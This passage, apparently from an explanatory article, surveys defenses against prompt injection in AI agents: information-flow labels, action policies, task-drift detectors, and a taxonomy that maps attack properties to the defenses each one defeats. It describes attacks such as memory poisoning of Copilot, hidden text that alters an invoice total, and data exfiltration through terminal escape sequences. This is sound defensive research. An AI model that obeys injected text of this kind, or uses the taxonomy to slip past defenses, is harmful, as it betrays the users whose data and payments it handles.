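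The labels can also prevent honest mistakes. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to answer some email. Priya has sent Alex the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has asked about them. A reply based on both emails may go only to people who could read both:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

The agent therefore can't send the reply to Marco without approval, and no attacker needs to be involved for this rule to be useful.

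Deployment is still at an early stage. Microsoft released FIDES in its Agent Framework in May 2026 as an experimental feature, and GitHub's command-line assistant has experimental support for some tools. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, from the security company Sophos, says that no production-grade version exists of CaMeL, which is a separate system from FIDES.

### Nine questions about context

Designers still have to work out which attacks a given restriction would stop. Chang and colleagues built their taxonomy for this purpose. The table phrases each of the taxonomy's nine dimensions as a question and gives the answer that can allow an attack to defeat some type of defense.

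| Question about the attack | Troublesome answer | Defense that may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system trust the source? | Yes | Rules that restrict only untrusted text |
| Does the attacker split it across several inputs? | Yes | Detectors that check each input separately |
| Can the user see it? | No | Human review of the visible page |
| Can a reviewer understand it directly? | No | Human review, and detectors that can't decode it |
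| Does it wait for a condition? | Yes | Trial runs on a substitute task |
| Does it change the agent's memory or settings? | Yes | Controls that cover only the current session |
| Is it about the same subject as the user's task? | Yes | Limits on unrelated actions |
| Does it change only content, leaving the choice of actions alone? | Yes | Checks on which tools the agent calls |
| Does it let the user's task finish correctly? | Yes | Checks that the agent completed the task |

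Chang and colleagues apply the questions to a real attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. A document about Albert Einstein made Copilot end its summary by asking whether the information was helpful. When the user answered, Copilot stored a malicious rule in its memory, which affected later conversations. By asking the sixth question, a designer could have noticed the missing control over memory.

Facts about a system can also rule out whole classes of attack. If an assistant has no lasting memory, attackers can't poison that memory, and the designer can skip the sixth question. A taxonomy of techniques rarely lets a designer rule out classes this way, since an attacker can try flattery, fake tags or fiction on any model that reads text. Chang and colleagues therefore advise developers to start with the answers possible in their own system, then look for classes that none of their defenses is meant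 to address. Costa and colleagues used a taxonomy of the user's tasks, rather than of attacks, to weigh security against usefulness.

#### Forty original cases and forty new ones

Chang and colleagues also compared several defenses in their experiment with 40 rewritten AgentDojo attacks. A language model rewrote each attack to combine three of the troublesome answers: the attack had to wait for a condition, concern the user's own subject and change only content. An automated check accepted 35 of the new versions on the first attempt and the other five within three attempts.

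When GPT-5.6-Luna ran the agent, none of the original attacks succeeded, with or without a defense, but seven of the new attacks succeeded without a defense. The table shows the results for the new attacks on three models.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no defense | With CaMeL | With PromptArmor | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Tasks completed, PromptArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 7 of 40 | 1 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 27.5% | 90% |
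| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 of 40 | 1 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 25% | 35% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 32.5% | 75% |

The questions correctly predicted one failure, that of MELON, which a conditional attack can evade by staying inactive during the trial run. Eight attacks on GPT-5.6-Luna succeeded with MELON, compared with seven with no defense.

CaMeL's result is more surprising, because fixing the actions in advance should do little to stop an attack that changes only content. Its policies may have stopped some of these attacks. But CaMeL also completed only about a quarter to a third of the tasks, so some of its apparent security could come from failing to produce an answer that an attacker could distort.

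PromptArmor, a language model that finds and removes injected instructions, allowed a few more attacks but preserved far more of the agent's usefulness. With 40 cases per model and one run of each, the difference in security could easily be due to chance. PromptArmor looks like the better choice in this table, but none of these attackers adapted to the defense. In Geng and colleagues' tests on a smaller model, an adaptive attack usually beat PromptArmor.

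### Detectors that look for a departure from the task

Some detectors also use context. They compare incoming text with the task the developer or user set and flag instructions that don't belong to it, but they don't restrict the system's actions. They need no list of permissions and, in principle, no list of attack techniques.

In *PromptSleuth*, Wang, Zhang and Gu (2025) argue that attackers can change their wording but always have to add an unauthorized task. Their detector uses a language model to judge how the tasks in a prompt relate to the intended one. They built a benchmark with three levels: the first repeats known techniques, the second adds newer ones such as emotional appeals and threats, and the third mixes several instructions into one prompt. Eight existing defenses showed clear weaknesses on the new material. PromptSleuth missed considerably fewer attacks than they did, but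 raised modestly more false alarms than the best of them.

This is encouraging evidence about unfamiliar techniques, but the same researchers designed both the detector and the new attacks. The sample attacks they print also tell a translation assistant to say "hacked", which is obviously not translation. A request to forward invoices would be harder to judge if the user had asked the assistant to handle the supplier's billing questions.

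*AlignSentinel* uses the model's attention, a measure of how strongly the model connects each token with others. Its classifier examines the attention between the incoming text and the user's or developer's instructions, then sorts the text into three classes: instructions that conflict with the task, instructions that agree with it, and text with no relevant instructions. A version with only two classes, conflicting instructions and everything else, was worse at detecting the conflicting ones. Helpful and hostile instructions often use similar words, and the extra class seems to have trained the classifier to distinguish them. This taxonomy improved the detector, but it sorts text by its relation to the task, not by attack technique.

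The paper reports that *AlignSentinel* also performed well in application areas absent from its training data and on IHEval, another team's benchmark. The IHEval result is better evidence of generalization, because GPT-4o wrote the examples for all of the researchers' own application areas. A new application area, such as shopping instead of coding, also does not necessarily involve new attack methods.

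Attacks that stay close to the user's task are hard for any detector to catch. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested this with pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. In one example, the clause was a claim that a corporate framework had already authorized the assistant to send acknowledgments, though the user had given no such permission. Prompt Guard 2 told the two kinds of email apart with an AUC of only 0.59, little better than guessing. It had little chance of doing better because the difference depends on what the user allowed. PromptSleuth and *AlignSentinel* at least take the task into account, but they would need an accurate record of the user's permissions to classify such emails correctly.

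### When the harmful action is part of the task

Restrictions on actions have trouble with the same kind of attack. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay Alice but doesn't give her account number. *APEX* (2026) points out that the agent has to read the number from a tool, so outside data determines the payment even though the user authorized it. A policy that permits such payments lets anyone who can change the stored number take the money, but forbidding them makes the task impossible.

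Garby and colleagues ran into this problem with their own agent. Only two of 1,296 attacked runs succeeded, and in both the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, which the attacker had replaced with different ones. The CaMeL paper describes the same case and places it outside its threat model. Garby and colleagues consider it a limit of any defense that tracks where data came from, because the user did tell the agent to obey the file. To catch the change, the company would need a separate record to check against, such as a list of approved accounts.

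An attacker may also want only to distort an answer. In an example from Chang and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of an invoice, and hidden text makes the agent report a total of $50 instead of $500. CaMeL would run the user's intended plan and still report the wrong total. Hostile text can also determine which branch of an existing plan runs. If the plan is to alert a manager about urgent complaints and file the rest, a sender can control which happens by making a complaint look urgent or routine.

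Designers often send doubtful actions to the user for approval so that the agent can complete more tasks, but this works only if the user reads the requests. Under FIDES, one untrusted document makes the rest of the agent's run untrusted unless someone explicitly removes it, so a busy user could face many prompts. Microsoft warns that frequent approvals make users less vigilant, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues worry that tired reviewers may accept unsafe actions. An attacker might then succeed with a well-worded email that makes a harmful request look routine to the person approving it.

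### Does the problem move to the list of permissions?

These designs replace a list of attacks with lists of sources, tools, labels and permitted data flows, which can also be incomplete. In FIDES, a tool that the developer forgets to label counts as trusted and public. GitHub's experimental labels treat material from private repositories as trusted, which a malicious employee or someone using a stolen account could exploit. Peters-Gill and colleagues' attack succeeded because nobody had treated a message between two agents as a route for untrusted text.

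Designers can also overlook a way for data to leave the system. Chang and colleagues describe an attack on an assistant that ran in a Mac's Terminal window. Text in a spreadsheet made the model include a special character sequence in its answer. When Terminal displayed the answer, it turned the sequence into a network request that carried private data to the attacker. A policy covering every tool would have missed this, because the agent didn't have to call a tool to send the data.

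So the problem does move, but to a place where defenders have more control. An attacker can write a new email in a minute but can't give the assistant a new tool by doing so. The company chose the tools and can list them. It can also refuse any action that isn't on the list, so a forgotten entry blocks a legitimate action instead of letting an attack through. Blocklists and malware signatures, by contrast, let through anything they don't include. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) adds that engineers can check an explicit policy against a specification without collecting attacks first.

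Repairs should also last longer. Once multi-CaMeL separates data from instructions between agents, the separation holds however the attack is worded, whereas a new example in a detector's training set may protect only against similar text. But the lists need revision whenever the company connects another tool, and refusing by default will block useful work. The company will then be under pressure to restore that work by widening permissions, which could gradually undo the protection.

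There is still little evidence about how well these designs resist attackers who study them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* includes a small test of Progent, which checks every tool call against rules about what the agent may do. On a small open model, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with knowledge of the defense did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging, but the researchers tried only one handwritten attack template. A stronger test would give attackers weeks to revise their attempts and reward them for finding an unlabeled data source, an overlooked way to send data out or an overly broad permission.
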